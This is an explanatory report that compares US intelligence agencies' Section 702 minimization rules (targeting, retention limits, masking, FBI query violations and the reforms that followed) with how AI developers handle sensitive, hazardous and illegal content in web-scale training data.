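# Minimization procedures for hazardous and sensitive content in AI training data: what the intelligence agencies' experience shows

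## What is minimization, and why compare intercepted messages with AI training data?

Minimization procedures are binding rules that limit what an intelligence agency may do with information about people it may not target. The best-known set belongs to Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allowed American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Because those foreigners also write to and call Americans, the agencies end up holding Americans' communications, and the procedures restrict how they acquire, keep, search and share them. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), must approve the procedures. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection went on. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, written for NPR, that the law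 lets collection continue until the court's current yearly authorization runs out.

Companies that train AI models have a similar problem. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, mostly copied from the web, and there is far too much for anyone to read before training. The copied material includes things the company never sought, such as laboratory methods that could help someone make a weapon, strangers' medical records, and pictures that are illegal to possess. The agencies have handled unsought material under written rules for years, and part of their record is public, including serious failures. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), the FISC found the FBI's violations of its search rules to be "persistent and widespread". That record can help AI developers decide which rules to copy, provided the two situations are alike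 in the relevant ways.

### An email and a web crawl

Suppose a woman in Ohio emails a supplier in another country, and the supplier is a Section 702 target. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) has judged that the supplier is outside the United States, is not a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, or one of certain US companies and associations) and is a plausible source of foreign intelligence. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes two ways the agency can then get the supplier's messages. "Downstream" collection takes them from a company that stores them, such as Google, and "upstream" collection takes them from the cables that carry internet traffic.

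The woman's email is among the supplier's messages, so the agency collects it too. It goes into a database open only to staff with the right training and a reason to look, and it may stay there unread. If an analyst reads it and finds it irrelevant, the agency should delete it. If it turns out to matter, the agency will usually replace her name with a label such as "USP1" in the report it sends to other agencies.

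Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs software that follows links and copies the web pages it reaches. One page contains a virology paper with a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory method) for altering a virus. Another contains a scan of a patient's record that the patient never agreed to publish. The software copies both, along with harmless pages such as recipes and football scores.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case like the patient's. Someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and wanted them removed. One of LAION's authors replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, since the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images".

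The virology protocol is more of a stand-in. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a web-scale collection, much of what they caught was ordinary published science, including a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease. They were testing for "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, shows that web text teaches models a good deal of dual-use biology (biology useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), but not that any one page is a recipe for a weapon.

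### What makes collection "incidental"

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* uses "incidental collection" to mean acquiring the communications of people who are not targets but communicate with someone who is. The agencies' explainer, *Minimizing United States Person Information Under FISA Section 702*, adds that Americans' information can also be collected when two foreign targets discuss an American who takes no part in the conversation.

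Critics object to the word "incidental". *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026), a paper from the campaign group Restore the Fourth, calls this collection "an intentional part of the program's design", because Section 702 draws on American companies, which makes it more likely that one party to a conversation is American. The NSA had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 and has refused to estimate how many American communications it collects along with theirs. Just Security notes that the volume may be large enough to stretch the meaning of the word. Both sides can be right, because "incidental" describes whom the agency is targeting, and an agency can target only foreigners while knowing that it will also collect many Americans' communications.

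AI developers can also expect to collect sensitive content. CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. Its curators wrote in the documentation that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They added some protections and released it.

The comparison is weaker on targeting. The woman in Ohio is one step away from someone the NSA chose, whereas nobody chose the patient or anyone connected with the patient. In this respect a web crawl looks less like Section 702 than like bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, which governs much American surveillance abroad and does not always require a specific target. In a programme codenamed SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days. Minimization rules for collection under the order broadly follow the Section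 702 pattern, but Just Security describes them as generally weaker, and no court supervises them. Anyone who applies the Section 702 rules to web data is using rules written for narrower collection.

Agencies sometimes need the information they intercept about Americans. Their explainer gives the example of a terrorist who plans to kill two particular Americans. The authorities need those two names to stop the plot and protect them. That justifies passing on two names in one report, but it does much less to justify keeping unread messages, which agencies may generally do for five years. The case for keeping them is that an agency cannot tell whether a message matters until someone looks at it, and that cutting the American's half out of a conversation can make the target's half unintelligible. A developer has a comparable reason for keeping virology papers, since a model has to learn from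 the literature doctors read to be useful to them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law, has a different principle called "data minimization", which means collecting only what is necessary for a stated purpose. Hong and colleagues think that gathering 12.8 billion samples "just in case" would seem to violate it. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, expect to collect more than they should use, and their minimization procedures govern the excess.

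### How a model takes in what it reads

Pretraining is a model's first round of learning, and the text or images it learns from are its pretraining corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers collect and clean the data, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and then run billions or trillions of examples through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

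A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A model trained on text typically has to predict the next fragment of a passage. When it gets this wrong, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. After enough adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the model would keep working even if the developer erased the training data.

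Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights again. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama model on military doctrine and humanitarian law to make "Defense Llama" for classified US government networks.

Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, which researchers call memorization, even though training does not store documents as separate files. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which people extracted personal information from ChatGPT, and others in which image generators, given a caption from their training data, produced nearly the same picture that went with it. The weights certainly contain some records but probably do not contain most of them in any recoverable form, so there is no simple answer to whether they "contain" the patient's record.

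By then, the record is also in several other places. The makers of CommonPool extracted image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022, downloaded the images, filtered them and removed duplicates. They published a table of the addresses and captions, with software that lets each user download the images again. A scan can thus pass from a website to an archive, then to the table, then to thousands of private copies, any of which may be used to train a model. Removing the scan from the original website doesn't delete the copies users have already made. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote.

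### Sensitive, hazardous and illegal material

Sensitive content is material whose exposure harms the person it describes or belongs to, such as a medical record or a password. The training dataset CommonPool contains credit card and passport numbers, and Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. Hazardous content is material that could help someone cause serious harm to others, such as weapons-relevant biology.

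Rules for sensitive and hazardous content protect different people. A rule about medical records protects the patient, who can object to the use of a record, ask for its deletion, or in principle consent. A rule about virology protocols protects anyone a model's user might harm by causing an outbreak, and the protocol never mentions these people. Nobody can consent on behalf of all of them, and the scientist who wrote the protocol usually published it on purpose.

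Masking, which replaces the name of the woman in Ohio with "USP1", would help with the patient's record but not with the virology protocol. Removing the patient's name prevents much of the harm and keeps the medical content, although a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify someone. The virology protocol has no name to remove, and it is dangerous because of the same details that make it informative.

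Minimization procedures were developed for sensitive content. Their terms, from "US person" to "unmasking", apply to an identifiable individual whose privacy is at stake, so the procedures carry over fairly directly to personal data in a corpus. For hazardous content, someone must first decide who is being protected and what counts as a danger to them, and the agencies' rules give little guidance on either question. Some documents are both sensitive and hazardous, such as a case report on a named technician who caught an infection from a laboratory experiment.

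Illegal material needs separate treatment because possessing it can be a crime. The main example is child sexual abuse imagery, which is illegal to possess in the United States and many other countries. A developer cannot keep such images for five years while deciding whether they are useful. In December 2023, the researcher Thiel found abuse imagery in LAION-5B. The dataset went offline, and in August 2024 its developers released a new version without the links that searches had detected. Like CommonPool, LAION-5B was a table of links, so its curators had not distributed the images themselves, but people who had used it to download pictures may have had some on their machines. The closest equivalent in the agencies' rules is purging, which means deleting information that an agency should not have collected or kept.

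### Four stages

The agencies' rules apply at different stages of handling a message, and training data goes through roughly corresponding stages. In the table, "unminimized information" means information that nobody has yet judged to meet the standard for keeping it.

| Stage | At an intelligence agency | Nearest equivalent in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Obtaining a target's communications from a company or from cables | Crawling websites or downloading an existing crawl, and choosing what enters the corpus |
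| Keeping | Holding unminimized information in restricted databases | Storing the corpus, and holding in the weights what the model learned from it |
| Searching | An analyst's query of collected communications | A user's prompt to the model |
| Sharing | Sending a report to another agency or official | Showing an answer to a user, or publishing the dataset or the weights |

At an intelligence agency, searching and sharing are separate steps. An analyst runs a query, reads the results and decides whether to write a report, and the rules on naming Americans apply when the report goes out. A public chatbot combines the two steps, because its answer goes straight to the person who typed the prompt. That person may be anyone, while an analyst has been trained and needs a work-related reason to search.

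American officials have already had to match some of these stages for models that the agencies use. Under the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), an agency that acquires a commercial model has generally not "collected" the model's training data. That can change if the agency is able to access the data in its original form and has the authority and intention to do so. If the agency fine-tunes the model on intelligence it has collected, the rules for querying that intelligence may apply to prompts. A prompt that returns information new to the agency presumptively counts as collection once someone copies, saves or uses the result. A prompt may therefore count as searching in one case and acquiring in another, so the stages are less distinct in practice than in the table.

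Published work rarely discusses minimization and AI training data together. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) comes closest, but it approaches the comparison from the opposite direction to this report. It asks whether the agencies' rules make sense for models that the agencies fine-tune, and concludes that they mostly do not. If a document must later be removed from the training set, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because only retraining reliably removes a single document's influence. Rules on sharing would require everyone who uses the model to have clearance for everything it was trained on. Rules on querying assume that a search retrieves stored records, whereas prompting a model triggers "statistical generation".

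These objections concern how weights work, so they apply to commercial models as well. Feldman grants that models memorize some passages but thinks known safeguards can manage the risk, and would apply the rules to what the user sees rather than to the weights. That is at least possible for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can filter its answers. It does not work for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and alter, because whoever downloads it can run it without a filter. That is why O'Brien and colleagues looked at the training data.

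## What do the intelligence agencies' rules require, step by step?

The rules for the Ohio woman's email all derive from one short definition in FISA, 50 U.S.C. 1801(h). Each agency that handles raw Section 702 material has to turn that definition into its own detailed procedures. The four agencies that do this are the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC).

### The statutory definition

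The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which approved that year's procedures, sets out the three parts of the definition that apply to Section 702. Under the first part, an agency must have "specific procedures" that suit the purpose and technique of the surveillance. They must "minimize the acquisition and retention, and prohibit the dissemination" of private information about Americans who have not consented. The procedures need only do this as far as is consistent with the country's need to obtain, produce and share foreign intelligence, so even the ban on sharing is not absolute. The definition contains no time limits and no list of things to delete. Those are in the agencies' own procedures, which can differ because the agencies' needs differ.

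The definition also excludes publicly available information. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) define this as anything a person could obtain on request, by research in public sources, or by casual observation. Nearly everything in a web crawl fits that description. The patient's scan was on an open web page, so the definition, read literally, would not protect the patient, however private the contents. To make these rules useful for web data, a developer would have to drop the exemption for public information.

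The second part of the definition restricts the sharing of information that identifies Americans. FISA divides "foreign intelligence information" into two kinds. The first concerns protection against particular threats: attack, sabotage, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, foreign spying and, since 2024, international drug trafficking. The second concerns national defence and foreign affairs more generally. Unless private information is of the first kind, an agency may share it in a form that identifies an American only if that person consents or a reader needs the identity to understand foreign intelligence or judge its importance. A report on a foreign government's trade policy would therefore normally leave out the name of an American importer who wrote to the trade ministry.

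The third part is an exception to the other two. An agency may keep and share evidence of a past, present or imminent crime for law enforcement purposes, even if the crime has nothing to do with foreign intelligence.

FISA also has a stricter test for information about Americans. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" one of the listed purposes, but information about an American must be "necessary to" one of those purposes. Suppose the supplier sells valves that could go into a uranium centrifuge. The supplier's remarks about stock and prices qualify easily. The Ohio woman's order qualifies only if the government needs to know about it. It might need to know if she were shipping the valves to a third country, but it would not if she were using them to repair a dairy.

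### From target to database

Minimization starts with the choice of target, before the agency has collected anything. An NSA analyst who wants the supplier's messages must "task" a selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number. The analyst must also explain in writing the facts behind the judgement that the supplier is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power.

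Section 702 forbids targeting Americans anywhere, and anyone the agency knows to be in the United States. It also forbids targeting a foreigner abroad in order to reach a particular person in the United States. This second rule protects the Ohio woman most directly. If the NSA targeted the supplier to get her correspondence, the collection would be illegal even though the supplier met every other test. But the rule depends on the analyst's purpose, and the same selector would collect the same email whatever that purpose was.

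An agency also may not intentionally collect a message when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States, or a message that mentions a target but is not to or from one.

Once the NSA has the email, it may pass a raw copy to the CIA, the FBI or the NCTC, and each then applies its own procedures. The same email can therefore end up in several agencies' databases under different rules. The FBI receives a narrower share because, with some exceptions, it may load raw messages into its analytic systems only if the target is relevant to an open, full national security investigation.

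At this point the email is still unminimized. The NSA must label such material and store it only in authorized repositories. *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) also requires the FBI to record everyone who opens the material and to audit those records regularly. Both agencies allow trainees to see raw messages during instruction and engineers to work with them when testing or repairing the systems.

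### When an analyst reads the email

An NSA analyst who opens the email has to determine whether it is a foreign or domestic communication. It is foreign if at least one party is outside the United States, so an email between someone in Ohio and a supplier abroad counts as foreign.

If the supplier was in fact visiting Chicago when the NSA collected the email, the agency must treat the email as domestic and destroy it as soon as someone recognizes the mistake. The NSA's director can make a written exception for that one message, but only if the agency had properly targeted the sender or recipient. The message must also contain significant foreign intelligence, evidence of a crime, information needed to assess a weakness in government communications, or information about an imminent threat to life or property.

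The analyst must also check that the email is to or from the target, since the NSA has to destroy messages that merely mention the target. The analyst then judges the content. The NSA must destroy information about an American "at the earliest practicable point" at which someone can identify it as "clearly not relevant" to the purpose of the collection, or as containing no evidence of a crime that the agency could share. Because the rule says "clearly", an analyst who is unsure about the valve order has no duty to delete it, and the email can stay until the time limit runs out.

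The FBI's rule on second readings is even looser. If one agent reads the email and finds nothing in it, other authorized staff may keep rereading the raw copy and reassessing it. This makes some sense, because an email about valves that seemed irrelevant can become relevant after an arrest. It also means that a finding of irrelevance does not by itself remove the woman's email from the system.

The FBI's procedures call for "particular care" with certain subjects, including Americans' religious, political, academic, sexual and medical activities, their dealings with the press, and matters concerning their children. This list is the closest the procedures come to a category of sensitive content, but it gives limited protection. An agent may not use such information in a report unless it meets the ordinary standard for foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. If it does, the FBI may keep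 and share it like any other information that meets the standard.

Lawyers' communications with their clients get stronger protection. If the supplier writes to an American attorney and the message contains neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime, the NSA must destroy it, whether or not it is legally privileged. If the message contains either, the analyst must take it to the agency's general counsel. The NSA must set apart privileged material about a criminal charge in the United States. When it shares privileged information outside the agency, it must warn recipients not to use it in a trial without the Attorney General's express approval. In 2025 the government made the four agencies' definitions more consistent, so all four now cover an expert witness working for the defence.

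### Searching for an American

Nobody may target the Ohio woman under Section 702, but an analyst may search the stored messages for her name or email address without a warrant if the search meets the query standard. In ODNI's summary, a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information. The same standard applies to searches about foreigners.

The test has three elements. First, the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, which rules out checking on a neighbour or a prospective tenant. Second, specific facts must make it reasonably likely that the search will find foreign intelligence. An intercepted message in which the supplier discusses sending restricted valves to the woman would probably be enough, but a general suspicion of people who buy parts from abroad would not. Third, the analyst must tailor the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material,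 for instance by combining the woman's address with the product's name and the months of the suspected shipment.

Section 702 also requires the agencies to keep a record of every term they use to search for an American. Since 2024, the FBI has needed a written justification and approval from a supervisor or attorney before such a search, and with narrow exceptions it can no longer search solely for evidence of a crime.

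The standard applies only to queries, which for the FBI means using one or more terms to retrieve unminimized information. Sorting the results by date afterwards does not count as another query. Running a script that replaces an American's name in a spreadsheet with "U.S. Person 1" does not count either, because the script's purpose is to minimize the information.

NSA searches to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States are exempt from the usual test. If one of these searches turns up information about an American, the NSA may share it only if a senior official approves on one of a few listed grounds. The government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in January 2025 that the NSA had never shared any such information under that provision.

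### How long the agencies may keep it

The limits below come from the NSA and FBI procedures of July 2024. ODNI (2025) released a newer set in September 2025, but the court found the minimization and querying procedures "very similar" to the earlier ones, and none of the revisions the court listed changes an NSA or FBI time limit.

| Material | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Americans that the NSA has not found to meet the standard for keeping it | Five years | When the certification that authorized the collection expires |
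| Raw information that nobody at the FBI has reviewed | Five years | When the certification that authorized the collection expires |
| Encrypted or coded messages at the NSA | As long as they are of use in code-breaking, then five years | For the five years, when the NSA decrypts or deciphers them |
| Domestic messages that the NSA director has kept as evidence of a crime | Six months, unless the Attorney General extends it | No starting date given |
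| Copies for testing the security of the agency's own systems | One year | No starting date given |
| Information under a litigation hold | Until the Justice Department lifts the hold | Not applicable |
| Information that meets the standard for keeping it | No fixed limit | Not applicable |

The five-year period starts when the certification covering an email expires, regardless of when the email arrived. A certification is the yearly document under which the government collects a category of intelligence. The 2024 certifications, for example, were due to expire on 4 April 2025, so an email from their first days could have stayed unread until 4 April 2030, almost six years later. Using one date for a whole year's collection is presumably easier to administer, but it lets the earliest messages stay unread nearly a year longer than the last ones.

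Officials can also extend the period. At the NSA, the head of the operations directorate may do so in writing for a category of communications the agency needs for intelligence purposes. At the FBI, an official at or above the rank of assistant director may extend it for material that probably contains significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and must renew the decision every year. The Justice Department tells the FISC about both kinds of extension. The FBI has a separate limit for information its staff have read but not marked as worth keeping.

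The exception for encrypted messages could be wide. It covers anything that "reasonably appears to be encrypted or to contain secret meaning", and it has no outer limit. Ordinary customers, not just criminals and spies, now encrypt their messages, and those messages might stay in the database longer than unencrypted ones. The exception is understandable, because an agency cannot judge the relevance of something it cannot read.

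The NSA may also keep evidence of a crime beyond the five years. Suppose the woman mentions that she has been falsifying her tax returns. The NSA may keep that message if it passes the evidence to federal law enforcement, even if the valves turn out to be of no interest. The FBI must keep anything its staff have reviewed that reasonably appears to help clear someone in a criminal case or discredit a witness, and must treat it as evidence of a crime.

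A litigation hold suspends deletion because someone may need the information in court. The Justice Department must identify the case and the material in writing. Only people working on the case may then access material the NSA would otherwise have destroyed, apart from individual exceptions made in consultation with the department. When the material is no longer needed for the case, the NSA must promptly destroy it.

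Both agencies may depart from their procedures when there is an immediate threat to human life, such as a hostage-taking, and no time to amend the procedures. They must report what they did, and the Justice Department must notify the court.

### Deletion, back-ups and wrongly chosen targets

If nobody finds a reason to keep the woman's email, the agency should destroy it when the time limit expires. Deleting it sooner can take more work, particularly if the agency should never have collected it.

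Suppose Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's paperwork and conclude that the agency may not have had a good enough reason to target the supplier. They notify the NSA, which has ten business days to start finding everything it collected from the supplier's selector. The NSA puts the messages' identifiers on its Master Purge List, which limits the use of those messages while the question is open. It has 90 days from the notification to finish identifying the material and restricting its use. Meanwhile, the Justice Department and ODNI decide whether the targeting was proper, and the department must report to the FISC if they have not decided within 60 days.

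If the decision goes against the NSA, the agency has 30 days to destroy the messages. It must also revise or recall any reports that used them, and tell the recipients of recalled reports that they may no longer use the information. If the NSA misses one of its deadlines, it must explain why, and the Justice Department must tell the court.

The FBI may destroy back-up copies later than other copies. When it discovers that it has collected something in breach of Section 702's prohibitions, it must purge the information and destroy every copy that ordinary users can reach. Copies in an archive that only system administrators can open may remain until the FBI destroys them "in accordance with normal business practices". If the FBI restores a system from that archive, it must keep the deleted information away from users and delete it again. Until the archived copies are destroyed, the procedures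 therefore rely on restricting access to them.

### Masking and unmasking names

If the email does matter, and the NSA writes a report about the supplier for other agencies, it will usually mask the woman's identity. In ODNI's example, a report refers to the foreign target as "Bad Guy" but calls the American on the other end only "an identified U.S. person" or something equally vague.

Under the NSA's rule, a reader must not reasonably be able to connect the information with an identifiable person after the substitution, so "the owner of the only dairy-equipment firm in a named small town" would be a poor choice.

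The NSA can name an American from the start, but only to a recipient who needs her identity for official duties, and only if at least one of several further conditions applies. For example, she may have consented, or the recipient may need her name to understand the intelligence. Other conditions include signs that she may be acting for a foreign power, may be a target of its spies or may be engaging in international terrorism, so possible victims can be named as well as suspects.

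Someone who receives a masked report can ask for the name. The requester must show a need to know it, and the legal rules for sharing must allow its release. The agency must document each request and its decision. In 2025 the NSA unmasked 24,487 identities from Section 702 reports at other agencies' request, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to compromise American critical infrastructure. A "US person" can be a company, so the total is a poor measure of how often officials ask for a private individual's name.

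Masking applies to finished reports, so people with access to raw messages still see the names. When the FBI moves raw information between its approved storage systems, it does not have to mask anyone. If the NSA gives the CIA a raw copy of the woman's email, her name goes with it. The NSA may also disclose raw material to a foreign government for help with translation or technical analysis. That government must limit access to the people doing the work, use the material only for that purpose and make no permanent record of anyone mentioned in it.

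The supplier gets almost none of this protection, because the minimization rules mainly protect Americans. Executive Order 14086 of 2022 separately requires safeguards for everyone's personal information and lets people in qualifying countries seek a review of their complaints.

### Who approves the rules and who checks them

The Attorney General adopts each agency's procedures in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Each year the two officials sign certifications describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. By the end of 2025 the certifications covered foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking. The heads of the agencies support the certifications with sworn statements, and all these documents go to the FISC, a court of eleven federal district judges chosen by the Chief Justice.

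The court examines whether the procedures satisfy FISA and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. It does not approve individual targets. It can appoint outside experts to argue points the government might not raise, as it did for the 2025 renewal. If the court finds a defect, the government must either correct it within 30 days or stop the collection (or not begin it).

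The court used this power in February 2025, when it refused to approve the first certification for drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not explicitly apply the "necessary to" test to information about Americans. The judge expected this collection to pick up more Americans' communications than the older certifications did, partly because the targets could be foreigners with no tie to any foreign power. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved them on 9 April.

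The court reviews both the written procedures and how well the agencies have followed them. The agencies have their own compliance staff, and the Justice Department and ODNI share external oversight. Justice Department lawyers examine every NSA targeting decision. The government must report to the court and Congress every compliance incident it identifies, even one that affects only foreigners. The court can respond by limiting or ending the government's authority to collect. An improper search that no one recognizes as improper goes unreported, so the court cannot respond to it.

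Some details of the procedures are becoming harder for outsiders to check. Earlier CIA procedures gave examples of information the agency could keep indefinitely. The 2025 version omits these examples, and the government told the court that CIA policy documents and training would include appropriate ones.

### The 2026 lapse

Congress set an expiry date each time it renewed Section 702, which gave it a regular occasion to change the rules. The 2024 renewal was due to end on 20 April 2026, but Congress later moved the date to 12 June. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at another temporary extension failed with opposition in both parties. Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June.

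Collection continues because transition rules Congress wrote in 2008 keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire. In March 2026, the FISC approved another year of collection, according to lawmakers and congressional aides cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court keeps its oversight role during that year and can still compel a communications company to obey a directive. Companies can challenge directives, and the law still protects them from liability for complying.

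The court's opinion and the minimization procedures that accompanied the March approval were still secret in June, so the public knows the 2024 and 2025 rules much better than the ones now in force. In a letter to colleagues, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) dated the opinion to 17 March and wrote that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He put the details in a classified letter.

As of 22 June 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702. One bill would have extended it unchanged, and another would have required a warrant to search for Americans' communications. If Congress passes nothing, the last authorization will expire in March 2027. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Senate committee chairmen have urged the administration to prepare an executive order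 to fill the gap if necessary.

Messages already in the databases would remain there after that date. If the secret 2026 procedures keep the five-year limit, an email the NSA collects this year could stay there unread until March 2032.

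## Why did the limits on searching fail, and what reduced the violations?

The Ohio woman's email does her little harm while it sits unread in a database, so her main protection is the rule that a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI broke that rule on a large scale for years. ODNI points out that the FBI has more reason than the other agencies to search for Americans, because a tip about a threat inside the United States is likely to involve someone who lives there. Until 2024, the FBI could also search Section 702 messages purely for evidence of a crime.

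### The 2018 ruling and the appeal

In January 2018, Congress required the agencies to adopt written querying procedures and to record each term used to search for an American. The FBI already logged all its searches, but it did not mark which ones concerned Americans or require staff to write down why they expected a search to find anything. The NSA, the CIA and the NCTC proposed to record both.

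The government asked the FISC to approve the FBI's existing practice. The court appointed three outside lawyers to advise it, and in July 2018 told the government it had doubts. The government then narrowed some unrelated exemptions for training and oversight but did not change the FBI's record-keeping. On 18 October 2018 Judge James Boasberg held that the FBI's procedures "as implemented" violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, though he did not object to the wording of the search standard. The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers* (2019) reproduces the opinion.

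An online encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, gives two examples from 2017. In March the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches connected with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings, though needing access is no reason to think that a person's messages contain foreign intelligence. On one day in December it searched for 6,800 Social Security numbers.

*Summary: Recent Rulings by the FISC and FISCR* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) reports that the court worried less about occasional slips than about searches that showed staff had misunderstood the standard or did not care about it. FBI policy encouraged staff to search Section 702 data routinely and as much as possible, while outside reviewers could check only part of what they did. The court learned of some violations late, which made it suspect that the FBI and its overseers at the Justice Department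 disagreed about what the standard meant.

The court favoured a remedy proposed by its outside advisers. Before reading the contents of any message found by searching for an American, an agent would have to write down why the search was likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. This would not be required if the search found nothing. The government objected to the extra paperwork and argued that agents would have to research people's nationality before searching, which would slow investigations and discourage searches.

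The government appealed instead of adopting the remedy, arguing that a log of every search necessarily includes the searches for Americans. In 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a three-judge appeal court, answered that nobody could use such a log to produce a list of those searches, or even a representative sample (*In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*, FindLaw). The court held that the FBI must mark which search terms concern Americans as far as is reasonably feasible, though agents could rely on presumptions and did not have to investigate each person.

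The appeal judges left it to the lower court to decide whether the FBI's searches had broken the Fourth Amendment, because the government had to rewrite the procedures anyway. Their ruling on records matters because an auditor can check searches for Americans only if those searches can be found.

### The 2022 opinion

Violations continued after the appeal. In September 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to explain how the FBI would improve and to set out the query requirements fully and explicitly. The government twice asked for more time, and the previous year's procedures stayed in force while the court waited. In its opinion of 21 April 2022, the court described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries".

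The count most often associated with this period is more than 278,000 improper searches. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the Justice Department judged them improper, and the problem was worst between late 2020 and early 2021.

The FBI had searched for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a research and advocacy group that wants tighter limits, cites the 2022 opinion for both examples. It cites other documents for searches about members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff, journalists and political commentators. The donor example illustrates the problem with bulk searches. If an agent had grounds to think that a foreign government was trying to influence a campaign, those grounds might justify searching for a few donors with ties to that government, but they would not justify searching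 for everyone who gave money.

The court still approved the FBI's procedures in 2022, despite several years of violations. In 2018 it had held that poor practice made acceptable rules unlawful, but this time it accepted that new rules and training would probably improve the practice. The court's later findings partly supported that decision. Blakeway-Phillips (2025), summarizing the court's 2024 opinion, wrote that the government had not reported suspicionless searches on the same scale as before. However, some FBI staff were still repeatedly misapplying the standard.

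### Causes and remedies

Much of the trouble began because FBI systems searched Section 702 messages by default, along with other records, whenever staff looked someone up. A routine background check could therefore become a search of intercepted communications without the agent separately choosing to run one. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 requires FBI systems to make users "opt in" to searching this data each time. This is probably the simplest reform, because it prevents accidental searches without relying on anyone's understanding of the law.

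The FBI's "batch job" tool runs many searches at once under a shared justification, so one mistaken justification could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the government offered to have an attorney approve certain batches before anyone read the contents of the results, but after the search had run. The 2024 law and FBI policy require an attorney to approve every batch job, whatever its size, and normally before it runs. ODNI counted 3,486 approved searches of this kind in 2025, and the FBI did not use the emergency exception to prior approval that year.

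The lack of a written reason made bad searches easier to run and harder to detect. An auditor who saw only a name and a date would have to ask the agent, perhaps months later, what the search had been for. The 2024 law's requirement is stricter than the remedy the court had favoured in 2018, because agents must write a justification before they run the search, not just before they read the results.

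Congress responded to the misunderstanding of the standard by requiring annual training and prior approval. The FBI initially allowed only attorneys to give that approval. It later considered letting non-attorney supervisors give it in some cases, but told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) that it had decided against the change for the time being. The OIG noted that compliance had improved after the FBI limited approval to attorneys. This is weak evidence that attorneys are better approvers than supervisors, because the FBI was making several other changes at about the same time.

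Late audits had allowed agents to keep repeating the same mistakes. The Justice Department must now audit each FBI search for an American within 180 days. In practice it does so weekly, and an internal FBI office also reviews every search, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). This blog post, by a supporter of Section 702, summarizes a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. An agent who misreads the standard could run many more improper searches in 180 days than in a week.

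Congress and the FBI also made the consequences of breaking the rules more serious. After a violation, the FBI suspends the employee's access to raw FISA information while it reviews what happened, and repeated mistakes bring escalating penalties. Field office leaders' bonuses and promotions depend partly on their office's compliance record. Supervisors can also face consequences for violations by their staff.

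Most of these measures began before Congress acted. The Brennan Center and ODNI agree that the 2024 law largely wrote existing FBI procedures into statute. For example, the FBI introduced its system of penalties in 2023. The law made the measures harder to abandon, but it does not account for improvements that came before April 2024.

### How many searches?

The yearly counts fell steeply, then rose part of the way back. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives the first figure, and ODNI also reports the others. Each count covers the FBI's reporting year, which runs from December to November.

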